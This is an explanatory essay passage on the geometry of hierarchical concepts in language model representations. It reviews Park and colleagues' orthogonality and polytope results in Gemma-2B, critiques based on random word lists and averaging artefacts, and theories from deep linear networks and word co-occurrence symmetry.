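The vector for dog is then the sum of three perpendicular parts: animal, mammal − animal and dog − mammal. This is the nested sum from the previous section, where the parts were e1, e2 and e3. Park and colleagues also predict that vectors get longer further down the chain, since each level adds a perpendicular part.

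### Categories as polytopes

A concept can have more than two values, as when an animal's kind could be mammal, bird, reptile or fish. Park and colleagues represent such a concept by the polytope (a shape with corners and flat sides) whose corners are the vectors of its values. This polytope is normally a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four.

They show why the corners for mammal, bird and fish should not lie on a line. If the corners were on a line, any move along it that made fish more likely would also change the odds of mammal against bird. In a triangle, moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side makes fish more likely without changing those odds. The argument extends to more values, as long as the model can assign them any combination of probabilities. The definition is looser and also gives a polytope for an arbitrary list such as dog, sandwich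 and running.

By (c), the polytopes at different levels of a hierarchy lie in perpendicular directions. Choe and colleagues use an example in which organisms divide into animals and plants, animals into mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, and mammals into elephants, tigers and dogs. The first division needs one dimension, the second three and the third two. Together they form a six-dimensional direct sum, meaning that a move within one division does not affect the others. This would be useful for interpretability, because a researcher could read or change the kind of mammal without changing the choice between animal and plant.

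### Estimating 957 concepts

Park and colleagues tested the predictions mainly on Google's Gemma-2B language model, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. For each WordNet synset, they collected the words in it and its descendants. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept only synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They merged a parent with its child if it had only one, and used one parent for each concept that had several.

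The average of a category's word vectors is the obvious estimate of its concept vector, but it does not make the projections of the words as equal as the theorem requires. Park and colleagues instead used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that looks for a direction in which one group stands apart from the rest and varies little within itself:

direction = Cov(g_w)⁻¹ × average of g_w, rescaled to length 1
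concept vector = (direction · average of g_w) × direction

Here g_w stands for the whitened vectors of the words in category w. Suppose their average is (1, 1) and their variance is four times as large in the first coordinate as in the second. The estimated direction is then proportional to (0.25, 1), because the first coordinate is a less reliable sign of membership. Many categories have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so their covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse. Park and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse and a standard correction that makes the covariance estimate more stable.

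### Do the vectors recognise new words?

To test the magnitude theorem, Park and colleagues estimated each concept vector from 70% of the category's words and projected the other 30% onto it. They divided each projection by the squared length of the concept vector, so the predicted value is 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The withheld members averaged close to 1 for most of the noun concepts, and random words averaged close to 0. As a control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might get the vector for "parliament", and repeated the procedure. The withheld words then averaged close to 0, even though the words used to estimate the vector still fitted the prediction.

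The averaging trick in the previous section would fail this test. Gemma's unembedding vectors for the words in a WordNet category do have something in common, and a sample of the words is enough to find it. But the test is easier than it may sound, because the categories contain several forms of the same word, so "dog" can be in the training set and "dogs" among the withheld words. Random words are also an easy comparison. Telling mammals from birds would be a harder test of a mammal vector than telling them from the rest of the vocabulary.

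The similarities between concept vectors also followed the tree. Parents resembled their children, and siblings resembled each other. After shuffling, parents still resembled their children because their word lists overlapped, but siblings were almost perpendicular. The resemblance between siblings therefore comes from the model's vectors, not from the word lists.

Park and colleagues attribute the resemblance between sibling concepts, such as mammal and bird, to the animal component they share. But this resemblance is hard to explain if their magnitude theorem holds exactly. "Eagle" should then have a projection of 0 on the mammal vector, just like "car", and a bird vector close to the average of the bird words would be perpendicular to the mammal vector. For that to happen, the parts specific to birds and mammals would have to point away from each other and cancel the effect of the shared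 component. The similarity between siblings is good evidence that the vectors reflect the taxonomy, but it suggests that the theorem holds only roughly.

### Are the predicted right angles there?

For every concept with a parent, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between the parent's vector and the step from parent to child, which is the child's vector minus the parent's. In Gemma-2B these cosines were close to 0, as (a) predicts. The cosines between successive steps down the tree were also close to 0, as (d) predicts.

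High dimension alone doesn't make the difference between a child and its parent, c − p, perpendicular to the parent p. Random vectors in a space with 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but here p appears in both of the vectors being compared. If c and p are unrelated and perpendicular, then (c − p) · p = −‖p‖², and if they also have the same length, the cosine is −0.71. For the cosine to be 0, the component of c along p has to equal p. When Park and colleagues replaced the true parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosines were far from 0.

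Shared words are a more serious problem. With shuffled vectors, the cosines between parent and child minus parent were still close to 0. The paper explains this with a meaningless child category, {dog, sandwich, running}, and a parent that adds France, scientist and diamond. Suppose the six word vectors are perpendicular, each with squared length L, and each concept vector is the average of its words. The child and the parent share three words, so

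c · p = 3 × (1/3) × (1/6) × L = L/6
p · p = 6 × (1/6)² × L = L/6

Since c · p = p · p, (c − p) · p = 0. The right angle comes from including all of the child's words in the parent, regardless of what the words mean.

Park and colleagues therefore drew a separate 70% of the words for each concept, so that a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The cosines for the real vectors stayed close to 0, but those for the shuffled vectors fell to around −0.2. The same algebra predicts a similar value, −0.24, for a child with half of its parent's words. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* reports a similar result for the real vectors in Gemma-2B, and for artificial vectors computed from a simple model of which words occur together.

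The 70% samples show that the right angles don't depend on the exact overlap between word lists, but not that each right angle is a separate discovery about the model. Two samples of animal words give similar animal vectors as long as animal words have something in common. If each concept vector is the average of its words, a parent p is the average of its children c, weighted by their size, so the dot products (c − p) · p must average to zero under the same weights. Individual dot products don't have to be close to zero, so it is informative that they are. The controls leave open whether categories without meaning could give the same result.

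Verbs gave similar results, as did nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger language model from Meta, so the pattern is not limited to nouns or to Gemma.

### Steering from plant to animal

The theory is about the effects of steering the model, so Park and colleagues also calculated those effects. They scaled the vector for a contrast, such as plant against animal, to length 1 and added it to the activation. They then measured the change in the difference between two words' scores, which is the logarithm of the odds between them. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this change over all pairs of words, first for the contrast they steered and then for one below it in the hierarchy.

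| Steered contrast | Change | Contrast below it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. On average, the same step hardly changes the odds of a reptile word against a mammal word. The theory requires no change for any pair, but the standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds for individual pairs often rise or fall by a factor of three or more.

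The numbers also depend more on the estimator than the results of an experiment on the model's behaviour would. The change in score difference is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembedding vectors, so it is the same for every text. Park and colleagues estimated the vectors for this table from all the words in each category, including those they then measured. Their estimator also favours directions in which the words of a category have similar projections, which pushes the changes for mammal against reptile towards zero.

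Some of the same researchers have since criticised score differences as a measure of steering. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out that the odds between two words can stay fixed while the probabilities of both change greatly. If "dog" and "cat" each fall from 40% to 5% because a third word gains, the odds between them are still even. In one example, they steered MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images to text, from cat to dog, starting from the caption "a photo of one cat". Partway through, the best-matching image showed a cat and a dog together.

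Their alternative, dual steering, averages the output vectors, weighting each by the probability the model gives that output. It adds the concept's vector to this average and then looks for an activation that would produce the new average. In tests on MetaCLIP-2 and the language model Gemma-3-4B, this disturbed unrelated outputs less than adding the vector directly to the activation. Park and colleagues conclude that final activations do not naturally have the flat geometry of ordinary distances and angles. The right angles in the 2024 study can still correctly describe odds, but they don't guarantee that a model's full set of probabilities will change as intended.

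### Where the results apply

The derivation depends on the softmax, so it covers only the last layer's activations and the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues describe the geometry of the inner layers as an open problem, because their method for finding the right coordinates works only at the final layer. However, *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports right angles between parent vectors and child-minus-parent vectors throughout the layers of vision and language models. It uses the average of each concept's members as that concept's vector.

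Golden retriever also could not have been among the 593 noun concepts, because each concept needed at least 50 single-token words, and golden retriever has no descendants in WordNet and only a few word forms. The evidence covers broad categories, so it gives little indication of whether the vector for a particular breed contains the vector for dog.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) tried the same estimator on mathematical concepts such as group and ring, most of which have names of several tokens. Gangloff had a language model write texts about each concept and used the activation at the last token of each text. The predicted right angles between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector did not appear. So the right angles found among Gemma's animal words don't automatically extend to every is-a hierarchy a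 model has learned about. It is unclear why, because the experiment differs from the original in its concepts, its layers and its use of whole texts.

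## Would meaningless categories show the same geometry?

Gangloff's mathematical concepts form a real hierarchy but lack the predicted right angles. It would damage the theory more if lists of words with no hierarchy, or no meaning at all, produced the right angles anyway. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) report this result in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran Park and colleagues' code on invented categories and on untrained vectors, got similar plots, and concluded that the original results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". Their conclusion holds for several of the tests but not for others, and simple arithmetic is enough to show which for most of them.

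### Emotions, toasters and an untrained matrix

Golechha and colleagues first tested lists of words for six emotions, such as "mirth" and "bliss" for joy and "anguish" for sadness. When they plotted the joy words against the vectors for sadness and for emotion in general, the words scattered around zero on the sadness axis. They had expected negative values, because joy and sadness are opposites. For the second test they made five lists of about 100 unrelated words each, one of which begins with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These lists gave similar right angles and polytopes, and so did the animal lists when random numbers replaced the model's unembedding matrix.

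The emotion test is the weakest of the three. Joy and sadness are kinds of emotion, so the theory predicts right angles there. The magnitude theorem also predicts that joy words have zero projection on the sadness vector because they are not sadness words, just as "car" has zero projection on the animal vector. Golechha and colleagues object that steering in both directions becomes impossible if opposites look unrelated. Subtracting the sadness vector would indeed make sad words less likely without favouring joyful words over "teapot". But Park and colleagues represent the contrast between two concepts by the difference between their vectors, and adding the joy vector minus the sadness vector would favour joyful words over sad ones.

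The theory does not predict this geometry for random words. These lists are not fully random, though. The words Golechha and colleagues print are all English names for concrete things, while a random draw from Gemma's 256,000 tokens would include word fragments and other languages. This problem does not affect the test on the untrained matrix, which has learned nothing about what words mean.

### Bleggs and lants

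To explain the result, Golechha and colleagues imagine a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a space of six dimensions. With as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular and equally long, whatever they were before. They then invent a taxonomy. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". If a is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), b is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on, and each category's vector is the average of its tokens, then

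blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)
lant − blegg = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0)
blegg · (lant − blegg) = 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0

This is the same right angle as for dog, sandwich and running in the previous section. Blegg and blegg − rube are also both perpendicular to lant − nant, as predicted.

Golechha and colleagues write the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c, which makes the product above −2 instead of 0. The example works only with the average, which also has the length that the magnitude theorem requires, because the projection of each blegg token, 1/3, equals the squared length of the blegg vector. Park and colleagues' whitening also subtracts the vocabulary mean, which changes the cosines between the six tokens from 0 to −0.2 but preserves the example's right angles.

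Gemma-2B has about 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its token vectors perpendicular to one another. Golechha and colleagues argue that it makes them close enough to perpendicular.

### What high dimension explains

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The cosine is a sum of d products, each about 1/d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Because positive and negative products partly cancel, the sum is typically about √d × 1/d = 1/√d in size. For d = 2,048 the standard deviation is 0.022, so about 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.044 and 0.044.

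Whitening brings a trained vocabulary to the same level. If the whitened vectors all had the same length, the average squared cosine over all pairs of tokens would be about 1/d whatever the model had learned. In this sense, Golechha and colleagues are right that almost all the vectors become nearly perpendicular to each other. Particular groups of words can still have similar vectors, because the pairs among a few hundred animal words, for example, are too small a share of all pairs among 256,000 tokens to change the average much.

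Suppose that the vectors for plant, animal, mammal, bird and dog were unrelated and equally long. Two of the four predicted right angles would then appear for free:

| Predicted right angle | Cosine for unrelated vectors |
|---|---|
| animal and bird − mammal | 0 |
| animal − plant and bird − mammal | 0 |
| animal and mammal − animal | −0.71 |
| mammal − animal and dog − mammal | −0.50 |

In the first two rows, no concept appears on both sides, so every dot product is close to zero. In the last two rows, one concept appears on both sides, which adds a term equal to minus its squared length. High dimension alone therefore can't produce the right angles in the last two rows, but the way researchers build the word lists can.

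### When the parent is the average of its children

If concept vectors are averages of word vectors, a parent's dot products with child minus parent must average zero, as the previous section mentioned. For a parent p whose words each belong to exactly one of the children c₁ to cₖ, with weights w₁ to wₖ equal to the children's shares of those words,

w₁(c₁ − p) · p + … + wₖ(cₖ − p) · p = (p − p) · p = 0

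This identity holds for any vectors in any number of dimensions. In the earlier example, with dog at (4, 0), cat at (0, 2) and mammal at (2, 1), the two cosines are 0.6 and −0.6. The cosines are all zero when the sibling vectors have the same length and are equally similar to one another, as they are for random word lists of equal size.

Park and colleagues use a different estimator, but they describe its vectors as similar to the averages. Shang and colleagues used plain averages to find right angles in inner layers, so the identity applies directly to that result. A reader's comment on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raised a related problem with the plots. The mammal words also help to determine the animal vector, so their position along the animal axis is partly a result of how that vector is calculated.

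This may also explain why Gangloff found no right angles. Each mathematical concept had its own set of texts, so a parent's vector was not pooled from its children's. Using the estimator of Park and colleagues, Gangloff got cosines of about −0.67 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine of ρ, the cosine between parent and child minus parent is −√((1 − ρ)/2), so −0.67 corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.1. By this formula, equally long vectors come close to a right angle only if they are nearly identical. Otherwise, the child's vector has to be longer than the parent's. Averaging tends to produce this difference, because an average over more varied words is shorter.

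### Polytopes are easier still

Three random points almost never lie on a line, so they form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. Golechha and colleagues add that a random vector is very unlikely to fall inside a polytope whose corners are other random vectors. Every point inside the polytope is a weighted average of the corners. In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with itself but only about 0.02, positive or negative, with each corner. Its dot product with a weighted average of the corners can't exceed its largest dot product with a single corner, so the vector must lie outside.

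This could fail only with an enormous number of corners. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. A new point is likely to fall inside the polytope of the earlier points only when there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d earlier points, which is roughly 10^305 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Meaningful data behave similarly. The paper reports that, in 30 of the 512 activation dimensions of a trained image network, the polytope formed by the training images contained about 14% of test images for handwritten digits and 1% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

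Park and colleagues predict more specifically that the words of each category gather at its corner. The words in a random list also do this if the corner is calculated from those same words. In a list of 100 random words, each word makes up one hundredth of the average, which is enough to bring its expected projection to the predicted value of 1. A 101st random word, left out of the average, would have an expected projection of 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Park and colleagues estimated the vectors for their polytope plots from the full lists, so the gathering of words at the corners is weak evidence.

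### Which tests do meaningless categories fail?

Park and colleagues answered the objection with the shuffled vectors and random parents described in the previous section. Shuffling the vectors among the tokens gives each category a random list of words but keeps the overlaps between lists, so it is a large-scale version of the toaster test.

The random-parent control is much less informative than it looks. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the child, so the contrast arises largely because the random vector has nonzero length. Nested lists of random words would also pass this control, with a cosine of 0 for their true parents and about −0.7 for parents picked at random. The artificial vectors in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*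 show the same contrast.

"Trivially true" is too strong, because random lists fail to show this geometry when parent and child come from separate 70% samples, and when the test uses withheld words. But real categories can show it even when the hierarchy is invented. Suppose someone declares that mammals, tools and countries are the three kinds of "zorp". If their vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the zorp vector is their average, and its dot product with each of them is 1/3. Its squared length is also 1/3, so the zorp vector is perpendicular to mammal − zorp. Separate samples would hardly change this, because 70% of the mammal words have nearly the same average as all of them. Withheld mammal words would also have the projection on zorp that the magnitude theorem predicts.

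The table compares this case with random lists. The zorp entries are predictions from the arithmetic, and the random-list entries combine arithmetic with results from the shuffled control.

| Test | Random word lists | Real categories under "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| Parent perpendicular to child minus parent, all words used | pass | pass |
| Random parent gives a different result | pass | pass |
| Categories form a polytope | pass | pass |
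| Parent perpendicular to child minus parent, separate samples | fail | pass |
| Withheld words have the predicted projection | fail | pass |
| Siblings resemble each other | fail | fail |

Only the last test bears on the hierarchy itself. Mammal and bird have similar vectors in Gemma, and the vectors for mammal and tool are presumably much less similar. But similarity between siblings is a weaker result than the geometry Park and colleagues set out to show. An attribute code would also produce this similarity, because mammals and birds both have eyes and legs, and both eat.

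The steering results are harder to classify because they were computed from the same words as the vectors. Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction. Adding any vector of length 1 therefore changes the score difference between two randomly chosen words by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.41. Steering from plant to animal changed the score difference between reptile and mammal words by −0.06 ± 1.22, a spread only slightly smaller than that for random words.

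Even meaningless categories can produce the intended effect. For two lists of N random words each, steering from one to the other should shift the scores of those same words by up to about √(2d/N). That is 6.4 for lists of 100 words and 2.0 for lists of 1,000, so the 5.13 for plant to animal is notable only if the lists were long. The 14.42 for scientist to contestant is stronger evidence, because the shortest lists that Park and colleagues allowed had 50 words, and random lists of that length would give about 9.

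### What a convincing study would need

Most of these problems have cheap remedies, and a study of right angles in a taxonomy needs several of them together.

- The words that define the parent, the words that define the child and the words used for testing should not overlap. Inflected forms have to stay together, or "dogs" will give away the answer for "dog".
- A whole branch should be left out. If the animal vector comes only from birds, fish and reptiles, mammal words should still have a clearly positive projection on it. A zorp vector made from tools and countries would give mammal words a projection near zero.
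- Shuffling should happen at two levels. Exchanging words between categories tests whether the categories are real. Keeping the categories intact, assigning them to new parents and rebuilding the parents' word lists tests whether the hierarchy is.
- Random lists should match the real ones in size, word frequency and part of speech, and should go through every step, including steering. An untrained matrix should too.
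- Lengths and cosines should appear separately, next to the values expected by chance. A cosine of 0 between parent and child minus parent can arise from several combinations of the two.
- Simple word statistics should serve as a rival explanation. Gangloff repeated the experiments on concept vectors with counts of the words in the same texts, and the counts told the concepts apart better than the activations did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.98, against 0.72 to 0.79 for the activations.

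## Why would a network arrange concepts as a tree?

The success of Gangloff's word counts raises the possibility that a network's concepts form a tree only because its training data do, not because the network needs a hierarchy. This idea is older than language models, and researchers have worked it out mathematically, first for networks that learn lists of properties and more recently for word vectors.

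### The Rumelhart network

The psychologist David Rumelhart trained a neural network on the kind of facts that Quillian had stored as a tree. *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, by Jones and McClelland, describes the data, which Rumelhart and Peter Todd published in 1993. The data cover eight living things, such as robin, salmon, oak and pine, and four relations, such as "can" and "has". Given "robin" and "can", the network should answer "grow", "move" and "fly". Its weights start small and random, and training adjusts them slightly to reduce each error. What the network learns about birds is spread over weights that it also uses for fish and trees, and it has no is-a links to follow.

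*Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2004) showed that this network learns concepts from the top of the tree down. Its internal vectors first separate plants from animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one bird from another. Developmental psychologists, including Frank Keil and Jean Mandler, had reported a similar order in children.

Rumelhart's network did not need category names to learn the tree. The training facts include such names, as in "a robin is a bird", which could have supplied the tree directly, but a later mathematical analysis showed that properties are enough.

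### Broad distinctions are stronger

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, simplified the network until they could solve its learning equations exactly. Their network takes an item as input, multiplies it by two weight matrices in turn, and outputs a prediction for each property. It is called a deep linear network because it has more than one layer and no nonlinear step. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but the network learns them differently when it has two.

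Their example has four items: canary, salmon, oak and rose. In a slightly fuller version of it, every item has three properties:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition rewrites such a table as a sum of simpler tables, called modes:

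table = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + s₄u₄v₄ᵀ

In each mode, v is a pattern over the items, u is a pattern over the properties, and the singular value s is the mode's strength. The first mode treats all four items alike and has a strength of √7, or about 2.65. The second has the item pattern (½, ½, −½, −½), so it contrasts animals with plants, even though the table contains no category names. Its property pattern is positive for "moves" and negative for "has roots", and its strength is √3, or about 1.73. The last two modes contrast canary with salmon and oak with rose, and each has a strength of 1. The animal–plant contrast is stronger because it involves all four items and the properties that pairs of them share.

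Saxe and colleagues proved that a deep linear network with small starting weights learns each mode separately. If a₀ is the mode's strength in the network at the start, then at time t it is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where τ depends on the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped. It stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off at s. If the mode starts at a small strength ε, it comes within ε of its final value after a time of about

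(τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

The network therefore learns stronger modes sooner. With ε = 0.01, it learns the mode common to all items by 2.1τ, the animal–plant contrast by 3.0τ, and the contrasts within animals and within plants by 4.6τ.

This order depends on having two layers. A mode's strength in the network is the product of a weight in the first layer and one in the second, and each weight's correction is multiplied by the other weight. While both are small, the mode grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, so a small difference in s becomes a large difference in timing. With one layer, the learning time is τ × ln(s/ε), which gives 5.6τ, 5.2τ and 4.6τ for the same modes. The modes then rise together, with no stage at which the network separates animals from plants but not canaries from salmon.

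The two-layer network does pass through such a stage, and during it the network makes a particular mistake. The prediction for "a salmon flies" adds up to

0.25 (all items) + 0.25 (animals) − 0.5 (salmon, not canary) = 0

Before the network learns the last mode, its prediction of whether the salmon flies includes only the first two terms. If the starting weights are small enough, this prediction climbs close to 0.5 before falling to the correct value of 0. The training data never shows the salmon flying, but the network has learned that the salmon is an animal and that one of the two animals flies. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who believe that worms have bones. *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2008) also lists beliefs that contradict direct experience among the things its theory explains.

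The result extends beyond the four-item example. Saxe and colleagues also considered properties that pass down an evolutionary tree and have a small chance of changing on each branch. Items with a more recent common ancestor then share more properties, and the modes again follow the branches of the tree, with the strongest modes corresponding to the broadest distinctions.

### The resulting vectors

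The theory also describes the vectors in the middle layer. Up to an arbitrary rotation, an item's coordinate for each mode is its entry in the item pattern multiplied by √a. The vector for canary is therefore a sum of perpendicular parts: one shared by all items, one that separates animals from plants, and one that separates canary from salmon. This is close to a nested sum, except that opposite branches have the same part with opposite signs. The parts come from the table of properties, and training does not separately reward keeping the levels apart.

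Typical members of a category lie further out along the axis that separates it from other categories. Saxe and colleagues define how typical a bird is by its value in the pattern that separates birds from fish, so a sparrow's value should be larger than a penguin's.

Networks don't always learn broad distinctions first, though. In a four-item tree, the contrast between branches is stronger than the contrasts within them only if siblings are more similar than items on different branches. Saxe and colleagues give examples of similarities that make the contrasts at the middle or bottom of the tree strongest. They needed such cases to explain why people often name things fastest at an intermediate level, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin".

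Properties can also cut across the tree. Animals of every species are divided into male and female, for example, and this distinction produces a mode that spans the branches. In the Rumelhart data, one mode separates red items from yellow ones within several pairs. Such modes represent reusable attributes, like the "young" vector for puppies and kittens, rather than levels of the tree.

Jones and McClelland checked whether a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learns in the same order. They turned the Rumelhart data into 92 short sentences, such as "robin can move", and trained a one-layer transformer to predict the last word. It first learned which words follow "can" or "has" in general. Then it learned to use the item, such as "robin", starting with the difference between plants and animals. It also made the predicted kind of mistake with the pine, the only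 plant in the data without leaves. The model became more confident that a pine has leaves before it learned otherwise.

They also compared the similarities among the eight item vectors with those in ten open-weight language models and found an average correlation of 0.73. But eight words form only 28 pairs, and a model that just separated plants from animals could produce much of that correlation. The order of learning is stronger evidence, but it comes from a model trained only on a list of facts about a taxonomy.

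### From properties to word counts

Ordinary text contains few sentences like "a robin has wings". In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart therefore start from how often words appear near each other. They use the following score, where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear together and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each word:

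M(i, j) = 2 × (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

The score is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance would predict, 1 for words that appear together three times as often as chance would predict, and never more than 2. Earlier work showed that word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors from text, finds vectors whose dot products approximately match these scores. So if the scores have a tree structure, the vectors should too.

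Nava and Wyart make two assumptions. The first is that, apart from noise, the score of two words depends only on the number of steps between them in WordNet. The second is that the score is positive and falls with every step. They checked both on English Wikipedia, counting words that appeared within 16 words of each other and giving closer pairs more weight. On average, the score for words d steps apart was close to

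f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

so each step divides it by about 3.4. This is 0.57 for a parent and child and 0.17 for siblings. Individual pairs depart from the average, and the theory treats these departures as noise.

### A tree with four leaves

The smallest useful case has only four words. Suppose each has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its sibling and 0.2 to its cousins on the other branch:

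| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Salmon | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Oak | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rose | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

An eigenvector of this table is a pattern over the words that keeps its shape when multiplied by the table. The factor by which it grows is its eigenvalue. For the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), the canary row gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1 and the oak row gives −1.1, so the pattern has an eigenvalue of 1.1. There are four such patterns:

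| Pattern | Meaning | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | all alike | 1.9 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | animals against plants | 1.1 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | canary against salmon | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | oak against rose | 0.5 |

To get the word vectors, we scale each pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue:

canary = (0.69, 0.52, 0.50, 0)
salmon = (0.69, 0.52, −0.50, 0)
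oak = (0.69, −0.52, 0, 0.50)
rose = (0.69, −0.52, 0, −0.50)

The dot products reproduce the table. For example, the dot product of canary and salmon is 0.475 + 0.275 − 0.25 = 0.5. With room for only two dimensions, it would be best to keep the first two. Canary and salmon would then have the same vector, but animals and plants would still have different ones.

The average of the canary and salmon vectors is (0.69, 0.52, 0, 0), which can serve as the vector for animal. Canary minus animal is (0, 0, 0.50, 0), which is perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues derived the same right angle from their requirement about steering, but here it follows from the similarities and the averaging alone.

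The largest eigenvalue, 1.9, is not evidence of a tree, because it would be the same if every pair of different words had the table's average similarity of 0.3. The other three eigenvalues would then all be 0.7, whereas the tree splits them into 1.1, 0.5 and 0.5.

### Symmetry and the two theorems

The patterns are so regular because the tree is symmetric. Swapping canary with salmon leaves the similarity table unchanged, and so does swapping the whole animal branch with the whole plant branch. Nava and Wyart prove that the same holds for larger trees in which the broader concepts are also words. They prove it first for binary trees, where every word above the bottom level has two children, and then for trees with more children per word.

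The first theorem divides the eigenvectors into two types. Some give the same value to all words at the same depth, so they distinguish only general words from specific ones. Each of the others belongs to a single branching point. It is zero for every word outside the branches below that point and has opposite signs on the two sides. A binary tree with three levels below the root has 15 words and therefore 15 eigenvectors. Four are of the depth type, and the other 11 belong to branching points.

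The proof for the second type relies on contributions cancelling. Suppose a pattern is positive for birds and negative for fish. Each bird can be paired with a fish at the same depth. "Oak" is equally far from both, so it has the same score with each, and their contributions to oak cancel. Multiplying by the table therefore can't spread the pattern from the animals to the plants.

The second theorem compares the sizes of the eigenvalues. The largest belongs to a pattern that is positive for every word, like "all alike" above. The leading eigenvalue of a higher branching point is at least as large as that of a lower one, because the table for a small subtree is one corner of the table for a larger subtree, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric table can't reduce its largest eigenvalue. Since scores are assumed to fall with distance, the leading pattern at each branching point has one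 sign throughout each side, so it separates whole branches.

For example, a seven-word tree might have organism at the root, plant and animal below it, flower and tree below plant, and bird and fish below animal. With the formula fitted to Wikipedia, its largest eigenvalues are about 3.5 for the pattern in which all words have positive values, 2.7 for the pattern separating plants from animals, and 1.8 each for the patterns separating flowers from trees and birds from fish.

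WordNet branches vary in size and shape, so the theorems hold only approximately for them. Noise also mixes patterns with nearly equal eigenvalues, so a single direction in a real model may separate both birds from fish and flowers from trees.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied a different symmetry, using the months of the year. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, so shifting every month by the same amount changes little. The eigenvectors are then waves, and the leading ones place the months on a circle, as researchers find in language models. Trees and circles may therefore both come from symmetries in how often words appear together, and a model wouldn't need a special mechanism for either.

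### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on binary trees from WordNet with three levels below the root. After excluding unsuitable words, they found 21 root concepts with enough descendants and sampled up to 5,000 trees for each. They compared three sets of similarities for the 15 words in each tree: those from the fitted formula, those between word2vec-style vectors, and those between Gemma-2B's whitened unembedding vectors. They built the word2vec-style vectors directly from the eigenvectors of the Wikipedia scores and used 2,048 dimensions to match Gemma.

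Patterns with equal eigenvalues can mix, so they compared eigenvectors as sets rather than one by one. They measured how much the space spanned by the first k eigenvectors from the formula overlaps with the space spanned by the first k from the real vectors. A perfect match scores 1, and random directions score k/15 on average.

Both kinds of vectors matched the formula much better than a control in which Nava and Wyart shuffled the vectors among all the words. This is a weak control, because 15 random words usually have little in common. A stricter control keeps the 15 vectors of a tree and shuffles only their positions, so that "oak" might take the place of "animal". The real arrangement also matched the formula better than this control. Smaller trees, with two levels below the root, allowed tests of 144 root concepts, and the real arrangement matched better for most of them but not all.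 The match was also much weaker for activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model.

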